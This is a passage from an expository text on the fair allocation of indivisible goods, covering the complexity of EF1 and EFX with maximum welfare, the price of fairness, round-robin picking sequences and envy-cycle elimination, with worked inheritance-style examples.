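2. Take the tied goods one at a time. If one agent envies the other, give her the good. If neither does, give it to either.
3. Run the EF1 test on the result.

The allocation so far is always optimal, so the two agents never envy each other at the same time. Each tied good therefore goes to an agent the other doesn't envy at that moment, and removing the good eliminates any envy it creates. So once the allocation is EF1, it stays EF1. If it is never EF1, the same agent fails the EF1 test throughout and receives every tied good, so no optimal allocation is EF1.

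In the variant where Ben's values are 1, 30, 30, 39, he ties with Ann on b and c. Ann starts with a and Ben with d. She values his bundle at 30 and her own at 10, so she gets b. Neither then envies the other, so c can go to either of them, and the resulting allocation is EF1 with the greatest possible total, 109.

With three agents the question is NP-complete. Aziz and colleagues prove this by turning a classic hard problem, Partition, into an allocation problem. Partition asks whether a list of whole numbers that add up to $2W$ can be split into two lists that add up to $W$ each. For each number in the list there is one good, and there are four extra goods. Call the three agents Pia, Rob and Sue:

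| | Each number good | $e_1$ | $e_2$ | $e_3$ | $e_4$ | All goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 0 | $W$ | $2W$ | $6W$ | $7W$ | $16W$ |
| Rob | its number | $3W$ | $3W$ | $4W$ | $4W$ | $16W$ |
| Sue | its number | $3W$ | $3W$ | $4W$ | $4W$ | $16W$ |

Every optimal allocation gives $e_3$ and $e_4$ to Pia and divides the remaining goods between Rob and Sue, who tie for the highest value on each of them. Rob and Sue each value Pia's bundle at $8W$, or $4W$ without one good, so each needs at least $4W$ to pass the test. The remaining goods are worth exactly $8W$ to each of them, so each must get exactly $4W$. Together $e_1$ and $e_2$ are worth $6W$, so Rob and Sue must each get one of these two goods, plus number goods that add up to exactly $W$.

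For the list 2, 3, 4, 5, $W$ is 7, and an optimal EF1 allocation exists because 2 + 5 = 3 + 4. If a list can't be split into two parts with equal sums, no such allocation exists. A fast method for the allocation problem would therefore give a fast method for Partition, and none is known. If Rob and Sue had only each other to compare with, EF1 would let one of their bundles be worth less than the other by the value of a whole good, but the comparison with Pia's bundle removes that slack.

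For two agents, the question is just as hard with EFX in place of EF1. EFX is stricter because the envious agent may ignore only the good she values least in the other bundle. Aziz and colleagues again start from a list of numbers. They create one good for each number, which both agents value at ten times that number. They add two small goods, which one agent values at 2 and 1 and the other at 1 and 2. An optimal allocation gives each agent the small good that she values at 2, so the least valuable good in the other bundle is worth 1 to her. If her share of the number goods is worth less than the other agent's, it is worth at least 10 less, and she remains envious after ignoring the small good. An optimal EFX allocation therefore exists only if the list splits into two parts with equal sums.

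Full envy-freeness is harder still to combine with the greatest total. If two agents have identical values, every allocation is optimal, and an envy-free one must split the total value exactly in half, which is Partition once more. Bu and Tao set out how hard it is to decide whether an allocation can be both envy-free and optimal. Small values here means that each good adds a whole number of points from 0 up to some fixed limit:

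| Values | Fixed number of agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, small | fast method exists | NP-complete |
| Additive, any size | NP-complete, even for two | NP-complete |
| Not additive, small | $\Theta_2^p$-complete, even for two | $\Theta_2^p$-complete |
| Not additive, any size | $\Delta_2^p$-complete, even for two | $\Delta_2^p$-complete |

The classes in the last two rows contain problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers from a solver for NP-complete problems. $\Theta_2^p$ allows far fewer calls to the solver than $\Delta_2^p$. Problems this hard arise because even finding the greatest total welfare is difficult when valuations aren't additive.

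The fast method in the first row keeps a table of every possible combination of the agents' values for all the bundles. With two agents, 60 goods and values of 0, 1 or 2 per good, each agent's value for a bundle is at most 120, so the table has at most $121^4$ entries. That is about 214 million, compared with more than a billion billion allocations.

### Finding the best EF1 total

Finding the best EF1 total is NP-hard even for two agents. Siddharth Barman and four co-authors proved this in 2019, but in their examples one agent's values added up to more than the other's. Aziz and colleagues tried to extend the proof to normalised values without success and left the question open. Bu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Maximizing Social Welfare within Fair Allocations*, settled it: the problem stays NP-hard. Their construction gives examples like this one, with two agents whom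 we can call Tom and Una:

| | p | q | r | s | x | y | z | All goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 100 |
| Una | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 100 |

The greedy rule gives Una only z, and total welfare is 131. She values Tom's bundle at 69, or 38 without x, so she fails the EF1 test. Moving x or y to her would lower total welfare by 12, while moving all four small goods would lower it by only 7, so the best EF1 allocation leaves x and y with Tom. Una then ignores x and compares y with her own z, and she passes if she values her small goods at least as much as Tom's.

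She therefore needs at least half of the small goods by value. Each small good moved from Tom to her lowers the total by half of its value to Tom, so giving her more than half lowers the total further. Giving her p and s, or q and r, provides exactly half, and the total is 127.5. With many small goods, getting as close to half as possible is again the problem of splitting numbers.

This difficulty comes from the size of the numbers. Partition is easy when the numbers are small, and the same is true here if the number of agents is fixed. Aziz and colleagues give a method that uses dynamic programming, which means building up the answer from smaller problems and storing each intermediate result once. The method hands out the goods one at a time, tries every recipient for each, and records two things for each ordered pair of agents $i$ and $j$:

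- the difference between $i$'s value for her own bundle and her value for $j$'s, and
- the good in $j$'s bundle that $i$ values most.

Two partial allocations with the same record have the same future, so the method keeps only one of them. When no goods remain, a record passes the EF1 test if each difference plus the value of the corresponding best good is at least zero. The differences also give the total, because

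$$\sum_{j\ne i}\big(v_i(A_i)-v_i(A_j)\big)=n\,v_i(A_i)-v_i(M).$$

If Ann has a and b, her difference is 40 − 60 = −20 and Ben's is 66 − 34 = 32. The differences sum to 12, so the total welfare is (12 + 200)/2 = 106.

For $n$ agents, $m$ goods and whole-number values that add up to at most $V$, the running time is at most on the order of $m^{n(n-1)+1}V^{n(n-1)}$. For two heirs with 60 objects and 100 points each, that is about two billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage, but for three heirs it is about $3\times10^{24}$, which is too many. With two heirs, allowing points to two decimal places would make $V$ 100 times larger and the bound 10,000 times larger.

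The alternative is to write the problem as an integer programme, a list of linear conditions on yes-or-no variables, and pass it to a general solver. Let $x_{ig}$ be 1 if agent $i$ gets good $g$ and 0 otherwise. Let $y_{ijg}$ be 1 if $g$ is the good that $i$ ignores in $j$'s bundle. The solver maximises the total of $v_i(g)\,x_{ig}$ over all agents and goods, with each good going to exactly one agent. For every ordered pair of agents, it must also satisfy

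$$\sum_g v_i(g)\,x_{ig}+\sum_g v_i(g)\,y_{ijg}\ \ge\ \sum_g v_i(g)\,x_{jg},\qquad \sum_g y_{ijg}\le 1,\qquad y_{ijg}\le x_{jg}.$$

The first condition is the EF1 test. The other two allow $i$ to ignore at most one good, which $j$ must hold. Dividing twenty objects among eight heirs takes 1,280 yes-or-no variables.

Aziz and colleagues compared the two methods on the 900 artificial cases, with 50 for each number of agents at each of three levels of similarity between the agents' rankings. An agent's values were her ranking of the goods, with 0 for the good she liked least. A proportional allocation existed in 71.3% of the cases and an envy-free one in 11.2%. Dynamic programming was faster with fewer than five agents, but the integer programme, which they ran on the commercial solver Gurobi, scaled much better to larger cases. Both methods took less time for PROP1 than for EF1. These are small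 problems, since seven goods and seven agents allow only 823,543 allocations, so we can infer little from the results about larger ones, such as dividing a house full of furniture.

### Settling for nearly the best

For two agents, the NP-hardness hardly matters in practice. Bu and colleagues give a fast method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best EF1 total, whether or not the values are normalised. Suppose the greedy rule has left Ann failing the test against Ben:

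1. Pick one of the goods that Ben won, and suppose that this is the good Ann will ignore. It stays with Ben.
2. Work out half of Ann's value for all the remaining goods. She passes the test if the other goods in Ben's bundle are worth no more than this to her.
3. Among the other goods that Ben won, let him keep those on which his lead over Ann is greatest in total, without exceeding that limit.
4. Repeat this for every good that Ben won, and keep the allocation with the greatest total.

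Step 3 is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable load under a weight limit. A good's weight is Ann's value for it, and its worth is Ben's lead. A standard method solves this to within 1%, or any smaller margin, in a reasonable time. If Ann ignores b, the other goods are worth 70 to her, so the limit is 35. The candlesticks c and d weigh 30 each, so Ben can keep only one, and the total is 106. Sometimes Ben then fails the test against Ann. Bu and colleagues show how to fix this by moving goods to Ben or swapping the bundles, which never lowers the total.

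With three or more agents there is no such method unless P = NP. Bu and colleagues prove that for any fixed number $n$ of agents above two, no fast method can guarantee a total within a factor smaller than $4n/(3n+1)$ of the best EF1 total, even with normalised values. For three agents this factor is 1.2. If the number of agents can grow with the problem, it rises to almost the cube root of $n$.

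These barriers depend on requiring exact EF1. If the number of agents is fixed and each agent may miss the test by a small percentage, a fast method can find an allocation with at least as much total welfare as the best EF1 allocation. This seems sensible for three heirs, whose points are unlikely to be accurate to within one percent.

The problem is also easier when there are only two kinds of agent, such as private and business investors, and agents of the same kind have the same values. Bu and colleagues used this case to prove the factor $4n/(3n+1)$, so exact answers are still hard to compute. But *Maximizing social welfare among EF1 allocations* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fast method that always reaches at least half of the best EF1 total, for any number of agents with normalised values. The best earlier guarantee for such cases fell as the number of agents grew.

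Their method orders the goods by the ratio of the first group's value to the second group's, so that each group prefers goods from its own end of the order. In each round, it finds the poorest agent in each group, the one whose goods are worth the least. If the second group's poorest agent doesn't envy the first group's, the first group's poorest agent takes the next good from that group's end. Otherwise, the second group's poorest agent takes the next good from the other end. These two agents can't envy each other at once, because each group has been taking the goods it favours. So nobody envies the agent about to receive a good, and the allocation stays EF1.

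Suppose Ann has a twin, Amy, with the same values, and Ann, Amy and Ben share the four goods. The armchair is at the twins' end of the line.

- Ann takes the armchair, and then Amy, who has nothing yet, takes a candlestick.
- Ben envies Ann, because he values the armchair at 1 and has nothing, so he takes a candlestick.
- Ann is now the poorer twin, and Ben no longer envies her, so she takes the last candlestick.

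The total is 40 + 30 + 33 = 103. This is the best EF1 total in this case, because if Ben had two candlesticks, one of the twins would fail the test.

To see why the method always reaches half, count each agent's value for everything as 1. The total can't exceed 2, since the first group's goods are worth at most 1 to that group and the second group's at most 1 to the other. Let $X$ be the set of goods that the first group receives, and write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two groups' values. The method's total is

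$$u_1(X)+u_2(M\setminus X)=1+u_1(X)-u_2(X).$$

The goods in $X$ come from the end of the line that the first group prefers. Both groups value the full set of goods at 1, so the first group values $X$ at least as much as the second group does, and the total is at least 1. For three agents, Ma and colleagues improve the guarantee from one half to three fifths. If the values aren't normalised, their guarantee for three agents is one half, and no fast method can do better unless P = NP.

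### What EF1 costs two agents

Some EF1 allocations are terrible. Bei, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, describe agents who each want one good, a different one for each agent, and value the others at nothing. If everyone receives a good that somebody else wants, the allocation is EF1 because nobody holds more than one good, yet the total is zero. The price of EF1 therefore compares the greatest total with the best EF1 total, and takes the worst ratio over all possible cases:

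$$\sup\ \frac{\text{greatest total welfare}}{\text{greatest total welfare of an EF1 allocation}}.$$

For Ann and Ben the ratio is 109/106, or about 1.03. To show how large it can get for two agents with normalised values, Bei and colleagues use a similar example. One agent values three goods at 32, 34 and 34 points, and the other values them at 0, 50 and 50. The greedy rule gives the first agent the first good and the second agent the other two, for a total of 132. This is not EF1, because the first agent has 32 and still values the other bundle at 34 after one good is removed. An EF1 allocation has to give her at least one of the last two goods, so its total is at most 32 + 34 + 50 = 116. As her three values get closer to 33⅓ each, the ratio approaches 8/7, or about 1.143.

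Bei and colleagues also proved that the price can't exceed $2/\sqrt3$, or about 1.155. Their method orders the goods by the ratio of the two agents' values, as Ma and colleagues later did. It starts from the greedy allocation, and the agent who has less takes goods in that order until she passes the test. Ann begins with the armchair, worth 10 to her, and takes one candlestick, which brings her to 40. Ben's two remaining candlesticks are worth 60 to her, or 30 with one removed, so she passes and stops.

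*A Complete Landscape for the Price of Envy-Freeness* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) closed the small gap between the two figures by proving that the price is exactly 8/7. Two heirs with normalised values can therefore always find an EF1 allocation with at least 87.5% of the greatest total. *The Price of EF1 for Few Agents with Additive Ternary Valuations* (Kyropoulou and Voudouris, 2025) shows that the price falls to 12/11, a loss of at most about 8%, if each heir sorts the goods into only three levels, such as eager to have, willing to have and not interested, and each level is worth the same to both.

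The stricter EFX test can reduce total welfare more. Bei and colleagues found that its price is exactly 3/2 for two agents with normalised values. Suppose one agent values three goods at 51, 49 and 0, and the other values them at 51, 0 and 49. If the first agent gets the first two goods and the second agent gets the third, the total is 149. The second agent has 49 and envies the first agent's bundle, which is worth 51 to her. Removing the first good would leave a bundle worth nothing to her, so the allocation is EF1. It is not EFX, because removing the second good would still leave a bundle worth 51 to her. An EFX allocation must therefore separate the first good from the other good its holder values, so the total can't exceed 100.

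### What EF1 costs many agents

Once there are three agents, someone may have to receive goods that two others both want much more. Kyropoulou and Voudouris give an example with six goods. One agent values the first three at 2 each, another values the last three at 2 each, and a third values all six at 1 each. The greatest total is 12, which leaves the third agent with nothing. If she received only one good, someone else would hold at least three of the other five, and she would value that bundle at 2 or more even after one good was removed. So she needs two goods, and the best EF1 total is 10. The price of EF1 for three agents is therefore at least 1.2. If values take only three levels, it is at most about 1.26.

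The loss grows with the number of agents. Bei and colleagues prove this with the same idea on a larger scale. Suppose 100 agents share 100 goods, and each agent's values for all the goods add up to 1. The first ten agents are specialists, each of whom wants a different set of ten goods and values each good in it at 1/10. The other 90 are generalists, who value every good at 1/100.

The greatest total is 10, which we reach by giving each specialist the ten goods that she wants. But a generalist who receives nothing fails the EF1 test, because there are as many goods as agents and she values them all. So each of the 90 generalists must get at least one good, and at most ten goods are left for the specialists. The total is then at most

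$$10\times\frac{1}{10}+90\times\frac{1}{100}=1.9.$$

The greatest total is more than five times this. For any square number $n$, the same construction with $\sqrt n$ specialists gives a greatest total of $\sqrt n$, while every EF1 allocation has a total of at most $2-1/\sqrt n$, so the price of EF1 is more than $\sqrt n/2$.

When Bei and colleagues published this result, they could show only that the price lay between the order of $\sqrt n$ and $n$. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Barman, Bhaskar and Shah, 2020) showed that it is of order $\sqrt n$. The paper gives two methods, one for cases where the greatest total is small and one for cases where it is large. Together they always find an EF1 allocation whose total is within a factor of $16\sqrt n$ of the greatest.

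The method for small totals guarantees a total of at least 1/2:

1. Give each agent exactly one good, choosing the goods so that the total is as large as possible.
2. Hand out the rest by envy-cycle elimination, which gives each good to an agent nobody envies and passes bundles along any cycle of envy that forms. Nobody's value ever falls, and the allocation stays EF1.

To see where the 1/2 comes from, let $F$ be the sum, over all agents, of each agent's value for her $n$ favourite goods. There are $n$ ways of giving every agent one of her favourites that between them use each agent's favourites exactly once and never give the same good to two people. The best of these has a total of at least $F/n$, so the total $T$ after step 1 is at least this much, and it doesn't fall afterwards. Also, since the final allocation is EF1, no bundle is worth more to an agent than her own plus one good. The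 goods that she ignores in this way are worth no more to her than her $n$ favourites. Adding up over all the bundles and then over all the agents gives

$$nT\ \ge\ n-F\ \ge\ n-nT,$$

so $T$ is at least 1/2. If the greatest total is no more than $8\sqrt n$, this is within the promised factor.

For larger totals, Barman and colleagues start from an optimal allocation and rebuild it. With additive values, the greedy rule supplies the starting point.

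1. Line up the goods so that each agent's optimal bundle forms one unbroken stretch.
2. Give each agent her favourite good from her own stretch. The goods between these form gaps that nobody holds.
3. If someone prefers a whole gap to what she has, move along that gap from its left end until the goods passed so far are worth more to some agent than her own bundle. Give her those goods, and put her old ones back in the line.
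4. Repeat step 3 until nobody prefers any gap to her own bundle.
5. Hand out the remaining goods by envy-cycle elimination.

Step 3 keeps the allocation EF1 because it stops at the first good that makes anyone prefer the new bundle to her own. Without that good, nobody would prefer the new bundle.

The line is divided into at most $2n+1$ pieces, made up of $n$ bundles and $n+1$ gaps. These pieces have at most $3n+1$ overlaps with the $n$ original stretches, so at most about $\sqrt n$ agents can have a stretch that is cut into more than $3\sqrt n$ parts. Since no agent's value exceeds 1, these agents contribute at most about $\sqrt n$ to the greatest total.

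Each of the other agents values any part of her stretch at no more than twice her current bundle. If the part lies in a gap, she values it no more than her current bundle. If another agent holds it, then by EF1 she values it no more than her current bundle after removing one good, and she values that good no more than the favourite she started with. Her whole stretch is therefore worth at most $6\sqrt n$ times her current bundle. When the greatest total is well above $\sqrt n$, the allocation achieves at least a fraction of order $1/\sqrt n$ of it.

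Ann starts with a, the armchair, and Ben with b, while c and d form a gap. Ann prefers c alone to the armchair, so she swaps them. The remaining gaps are now a and d, and neither person prefers either one to what they hold. If the armchair then goes to Ann and d to Ben, the total is 106. But neither envies the other before the armchair is given out, so envy-cycle elimination could equally give it to Ben. Ann would then envy him and get d, and the total would be only 94. *Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (Celine and Suksompong, 2026) shows that choosing the good and its recipient together, to add the most value each time, greatly reduces the worst-case loss.

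The guarantee of Barman and colleagues is mainly useful when there are many agents. It ensures at least $1/(16\sqrt n)$ of the greatest total welfare, while taking turns in a well-chosen order already ensures $1/n$, so their guarantee is stronger only above 256 agents. With 100 agents, theirs is 1/160 and taking turns gives 1/100. Maximising Nash welfare also gives an EF1 allocation, but it can lose a factor of order $n$, so it can't give a guarantee of order $1/\sqrt n$.

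All these figures assume normalised values. Bu and colleagues proved that without this assumption, the price of EF1 is exactly $n$. In an example from Barman and colleagues that comes close to this, one agent values each of $n$ goods at $n$, and the others value each good at $1/n$. Giving everything to the first agent produces a total of $n^2$. There are as many goods as agents, so an EF1 allocation must give each agent exactly one, and the total is then below $n+1$. For 100 agents, the total falls from 10,000 to about 101.

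For two agents, the price of fairness is exactly 2. In the earlier example of ten goods that one agent values at 1 each and the other at a billion each, only a five–five split is EF1, and it reduces the total from ten billion to just over five billion.

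## Taking turns and other sequential rules that keep EF1

The methods for finding the best EF1 allocation require everyone's values for every good, and often a computer. People clearing a flat can reach an EF1 allocation with much less effort by taking turns. They may lose some total welfare that way, and how much depends largely on who picks first.

Round-robin works as follows:

1. Put the agents in some order.
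2. Let each agent in turn take her favourite of the goods that remain.
3. When everyone has picked once, go through the same order again, and continue until no goods remain.

If values are additive and everyone picks honestly, the result is always EF1. To see why, compare Ann with Ben.

- If Ann comes before Ben in the order, then whatever he took in a round was still there when she picked in that round. She values her pick at least as much as his in every round, so she doesn't envy him.
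- If Ben comes before Ann, leave out his first pick. His second pick was still there when she made her first, his third was there when she made her second, and so on. She therefore values her bundle at least as much as his without that first pick.

The proof uses only how each agent ranks the goods, so the units of the agents' values don't matter. If one agent values each of ten goods at 1 and another values each at a billion, round-robin gives them five each.

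### Who picks first

In the Ann and Ben example, suppose Ann picks first. She takes a candlestick, Ben takes another, Ann takes the third, and Ben is left with the armchair. Ann's bundle is worth 60 to her and Ben's is worth 34 to him, for a total of 94. If Ben picks first, he gets two candlesticks and Ann gets one candlestick and the armchair, for a total of 66 + 40 = 106, the highest of any EF1 allocation. The armchair goes to whoever picks second, and Ann values it 9 points more than Ben does.

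A bad picking order can lose far more welfare. Suppose Vera and Will are sharing 100 books. Vera values each at 1 point, and Will puts all his 100 points on a single signed copy. If Vera picks first, she may well take the signed copy, since all the books are worth the same to her. She would then end up with 50 points and Will with none, for a total of 50. If Will picks first, the total is 150. The greatest possible total is 199.

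Bei and colleagues extend this example to $n$ agents, with an order in which each agent who wants only one good loses it to the agent just before her. With many goods, the greatest total is then close to $n^2$ times the round-robin total. The ratio never exceeds $n^2$ when values are normalised so that each agent values all the goods together at 1. No total can then exceed $n$, and the agent who picks first envies nobody, so her round-robin bundle is worth at least $1/n$ to her.

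With the best order, the worst-case loss falls to a factor of $n$. The proof uses a uniformly random order. An agent who picks $j$-th gets at least as much value as she would from her $j$-th, $(n+j)$-th, $(2n+j)$-th, … favourite goods together. Across the $n$ possible positions, these sets include every good exactly once, so her average value is at least $1/n$. The average total is therefore at least 1, so some order has a total of at least 1.

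The proof shows that a good order exists but doesn't identify it. An executor who knows everyone's values can try all the orders, and there are only 40,320 for eight heirs. If the heirs walk round the flat picking things, nobody knows everyone's values, so they can't compare the orders this way, and drawing lots is the natural choice.

Even with the best order, round-robin sometimes loses almost the full factor of $n$. Suppose Vera values ten of the 100 books at 10 each and the rest at nothing, while Will values every book at 1. If Will happens to pick from Vera's ten while they last, each of them gets five of the ten and 50 books in all, for a total of 100, whoever picks first. Giving Vera her ten books and Will the other 90 would make the total 190. Changing the order from one round to the next doesn't help, because each agent still picks once per round. For two agents with normalised values,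 round-robin can lose almost half of the greatest total, whereas the best EF1 allocation never loses more than an eighth.

In the corresponding example for many agents, the number of goods grows exponentially with the number of agents, because each agent must want many times more goods than the one before. Bei and colleagues prove that with $m$ goods the best order loses at most a factor of $O(\sqrt n\log(mn))$, which is much smaller than $n$ when there are many agents and a moderate number of goods.

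### Other picking orders

A picking sequence is any list of which agent picks at each step. Round-robin for two agents is 1 2 1 2 1 2, and a common alternative, 1 2 2 1 1 2, reverses the order in every other round. Picking sequences suit people who would rather not assign numerical values to heirlooms, because each person reveals only her picks.

A sequence is recursively balanced if, at every point, the numbers of turns any two agents have had differ by at most one. The proof that round-robin is EF1 works for all of these sequences, because an agent's $r$-th turn always comes before anyone else's $(r+1)$-th turn. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2025) point out in *Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* that no other sequence always gives EF1. For example, if the sequence starts 1 1 2 and both agents value only the same two goods, agent 1 gets both.

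Which sequence gives the largest total depends on the agents' tastes, so researchers have looked at the average. Kalinowski, Narodytska and Walsh (2013), in *A Social Welfare Optimal Sequential Allocation Procedure*, assume that an agent's value for a good depends only on its rank. With six goods, her favourite is worth 6 points, the next 5, and so on down to 1. Each agent's ranking is random and independent of the others'. For two agents, they prove that strict alternation has the largest expected total of all picking sequences, for any number of goods. Their formulas give these figures for six goods:

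| Method | First agent | Second agent | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule, ties broken at random | 13.42 | 13.42 | 26.83 |
| 1 2 1 2 1 2 | 14.00 | 12.40 | 26.40 |
| 1 2 2 1 1 2 | 13.50 | 12.83 | 26.33 |
| 1 1 1 2 2 2 | 15.00 | 10.50 | 25.50 |
| A coin toss for each good | 10.50 | 10.50 | 21.00 |

To see why alternation does well, suppose $p$ goods remain. The agent who picks takes her favourite, worth $p$ points, and her other goods are worth 1 to $p-1$ points as before. For the other agent, this removes a random good. Consider the good that now has $q-1$ goods below it on the other agent's list. It is worth $q+1$ points to her if the removed good was below it, and $q$ otherwise. The removed good was below it with probability $q/p$, so it is worth $q(p+1)/p$ points on average.

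So if the picker expects $U$ points from the rest of the sequence, and the waiting agent expects $W$ when we number the remaining goods afresh from 1 to $p-1$, the expected total is

$$p+U+\frac{p+1}{p}\,W.$$

Whichever agent picks now gets the same $p$ points. Waiting multiplies an agent's expected later points by slightly more than one, so the agent who expects more from the rest of the sequence should wait. If the rest is 2 1 2 1 2, the second agent expects 10.63 points and the first expects 8, so the first agent should pick now, which makes the full sequence 1 2 1 2 1 2.

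This is not yet a proof, because each choice also affects what the agents expect when we add further turns at the start. Kalinowski and colleagues report that a simple induction fails for this reason, so they prove a stronger statement instead.

Taking turns also gives nearly as much total welfare as the greedy rule, which requires both full rankings. With 30 goods, the expected totals are about 611 for taking turns and 615 for the greedy rule.

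In particular cases, another sequence can give a higher total than alternation. Suppose one agent ranks six goods 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other ranks them 1, 6, 2, 3, 4, 5. Alternation gives a total of 23, while the sequence 1 2 1 1 1 1 gives 25, the greatest possible. But the second agent gets only good 6, so the result isn't EF1. Kalinowski and colleagues note that alternation isn't always best on average if each agent values her top few goods equally and the rest at zero. They left the question open for more than two agents.

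An executor might care more about fairness between the first and last pickers. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen compare all balanced sequences that have the same first round. They first measure how much more the worst-off agent could have had under another such sequence. The worst case is the same for every sequence. With enough goods, the worst-off agent could have had up to twice as much if there are two or three agents, and up to three times as much if there are four to seven.

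The sequences do differ in how much each agent is sure to get of her maximin share, the value she could secure by dividing the goods herself and receiving the worst bundle. For three agents and nine goods, the guarantees are as follows:

| Sequence | Turns of the agent who picks last in the first round | Guaranteed part of the maximin share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3, 1 2 3, 1 2 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1/3 |
| 1 2 3, 3 2 1, 1 2 3 | 3, 4, 9 | 1/3 |
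| 1 2 3, 3 1 2, 3 1 2 | 3, 4, 7 | 3/7 |

The agent who picks third may lose two very valuable goods before her first turn. Suppose she values the other seven at 1 each. Her maximin share is 7, because she could put each valuable good in its own bundle and the rest in the third. A balanced sequence gives her at most three of the seven, so 3/7 of the maximin share is the best possible guarantee.

Reversing the order in every other round has the same guarantee here as round-robin, although it looks fairer. If only six of the other goods are worth anything to her and the other agents keep taking them, she gets two by her second turn and the remaining four are gone before her third, which leaves her with a third of her maximin share. Letting her go first in every round after the first avoids this. The advantage shrinks as the number of goods grows, and with 30 goods the guarantee is 10/28, or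 about 36%, compared with 33% for round-robin.

### Picking with the others in mind

An agent who knows what the others want can often do better than by always taking her favourite remaining good. Suppose Vera picks first and values a piano at 50, a clock at 40 and a lamp at 10. Will prefers the clock to the lamp and the lamp to the piano. If Vera takes the piano, Will takes the clock and she gets the lamp, for a total of 60. If she takes the clock first, Will takes the lamp and she gets the piano, for a total of 90.

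Kalinowski and colleagues show that this doesn't change their result for two agents. When both agents know each other's rankings and plan ahead, we can find the outcome by reading the sequence backwards and giving each agent, at each of her turns, the remaining good that the other agent likes least. In the example, Vera gets the piano, Will gets the lamp and Vera gets the clock. Strict alternation read backwards is still strict alternation, so it gives the largest expected total here too.

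Fairness is a harder question. Suppose each agent hands in a ranking, true or false, and a clerk then makes her picks according to it. A set of rankings is a pure Nash equilibrium if no agent could get a bundle she values more by changing only her own ranking. In 2021, six researchers claimed that every such equilibrium of round-robin is EF1 when we judge it by the agents' true values. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*, who include five of the six, show that this is wrong. In their counterexample, three agents share eight goods. Call them Hal, Ida and Jo, in picking order:

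| | a, b, c | x, y, z | p, q | Ranking handed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | a b c x y z p q |
| Ida | 8 each | 5 each | 2 each | x y z a b c p q |
| Jo | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | p x y q z a b c |

Hal gets a, b and c, Ida gets x, y and z, and Jo gets p and q. Ida values her own bundle at 15 and Hal's at 24. She would still value Hal's at 16 with one good removed, so the allocation isn't EF1.

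Nobody can gain by changing their ranking. Hal and Jo each value all the goods equally, and Hal always receives three goods and Jo two. Ida can get b or c by asking for it early, but Hal then takes the other. Once a, b and c are gone, Hal starts on x, y and z, which Jo is also taking. The best Ida can do is one good worth 8, one worth 5 and one worth 2, which also total 15.

The 2021 proof replaced an agent's values with a series of modified ones. One step relied on her ranking still being the best response under the modified values, which is not guaranteed.

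Weaker guarantees hold for every balanced sequence. In any equilibrium, each agent values her own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's bundle with one good removed. The allocation is also PROP1. To prove this, Amanatidis and colleagues consider an agent who changes her ranking to ask first for the goods in her bundle that she values more than any good she did not get, and then picks honestly. They show that she can always secure those goods, in the same order as before.

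After that, the usual round-by-round comparison applies, except that the good we leave out of each other bundle is worth no more to her than the best good outside her original bundle. Adding that best good to her new bundle would therefore bring her to her proportional share. In an equilibrium, her original bundle is worth at least as much to her as the new one, so adding the same good to it would also bring her to that share. With two agents, the same argument gives full EF1.

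The true guarantee for three or more agents is between a half and two thirds. Amanatidis and colleagues construct equilibria in which an agent values her own goods at 2 each and envies another agent who holds the same number of goods, which she values at 3 each. For every two of those she takes, she loses at least three of her own, so she gains nothing by taking them. With ten goods each, she values her own bundle at 20 and the other at 27 after one good is removed from it. As the number of goods grows, the ratio of these two values approaches two thirds.

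There is always at least one equilibrium that gives the same allocation as honest picking, which is EF1, but the agents are not guaranteed to reach it.

### Passing bundles around

Round-robin relies on additive values. Envy-cycle elimination, which Richard Lipton and his three co-authors published in 2004, gives an EF1 allocation whenever having more goods is never worse. It needs to know how each agent compares the bundles, and it works as follows:

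1. Give any remaining good to any agent whom nobody envies.
2. If some agents now envy each other in a circle, give each of them the bundle she envies. Repeat this until no circle remains.
3. Go back to step 1 until no goods remain.

Step 1 always finds a recipient. Suppose we go from any agent to someone who envies her, then to someone who envies that agent, and so on. If there is no circle of envy, we never return to an earlier agent, so we must end at an agent whom nobody envies. Step 2 always ends because each exchange makes everyone in the circle better off and nobody worse off, and there are finitely many ways to assign the same bundles.

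The allocation is EF1 at every stage. Just before any bundle received its latest good, nobody envied its holder, so everyone valued their own bundle at least as much as that one. The bundle may have changed hands since then, but no one's value for their own bundle has fallen. Everyone therefore still values their own bundle at least as much as that one without its latest good.

If all agents rank the goods in the same order, handing them out from most to least valuable also makes the result EFX, because the last good added to each bundle is then the one in it that everybody values least.

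When goods are worth much more together than apart, any method that keeps EF1 can lose almost all of the possible total welfare. Celine and Suksompong give an example in which each agent values all the goods together at 1 and any smaller bundle at almost 0. No EF1 allocation gives one agent everything, so every agent's bundle is worth almost 0 to them.

With additive and normalised values, the total depends on the choices in step 1. The best choices give a total at least as high as the best round-robin order, because envy-cycle elimination can produce any round-robin allocation by giving the same goods to the same agents in reverse order. For Ann and Ben with Ben picking first, Ann gets the armchair, then Ben a candlestick, Ann a candlestick and Ben the last one. Nobody envies the recipient at any step. So with the best choices, the procedure's total is always within a factor of $n$ of the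 greatest total.

With the wrong choices, the greatest possible total can be $n^2$ times the total the procedure reaches. The ratio can't be larger because, after the last circle is removed, at least one agent envies nobody, and her bundle is worth at least $1/n$ to her. This guarantee requires running step 2 again after the final good is allocated, which Lipton's original version doesn't do. Without that step, each agent could end up with a good that only someone else wants, for a total of zero.

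### Making the choices greedily

The obvious improvement is to bring the greedy rule into step 1. If the goods come in a fixed order, we can give each one to whoever values it most among the agents nobody envies. Celine and Suksompong prove that this doesn't improve the worst case, which remains $n^2$. The following example with two agents, built on their idea, comes close to it:

| | p | q | r | s | All four |
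|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1 | 1 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Will | 2 | 50 | 47 | 1 | 100 |

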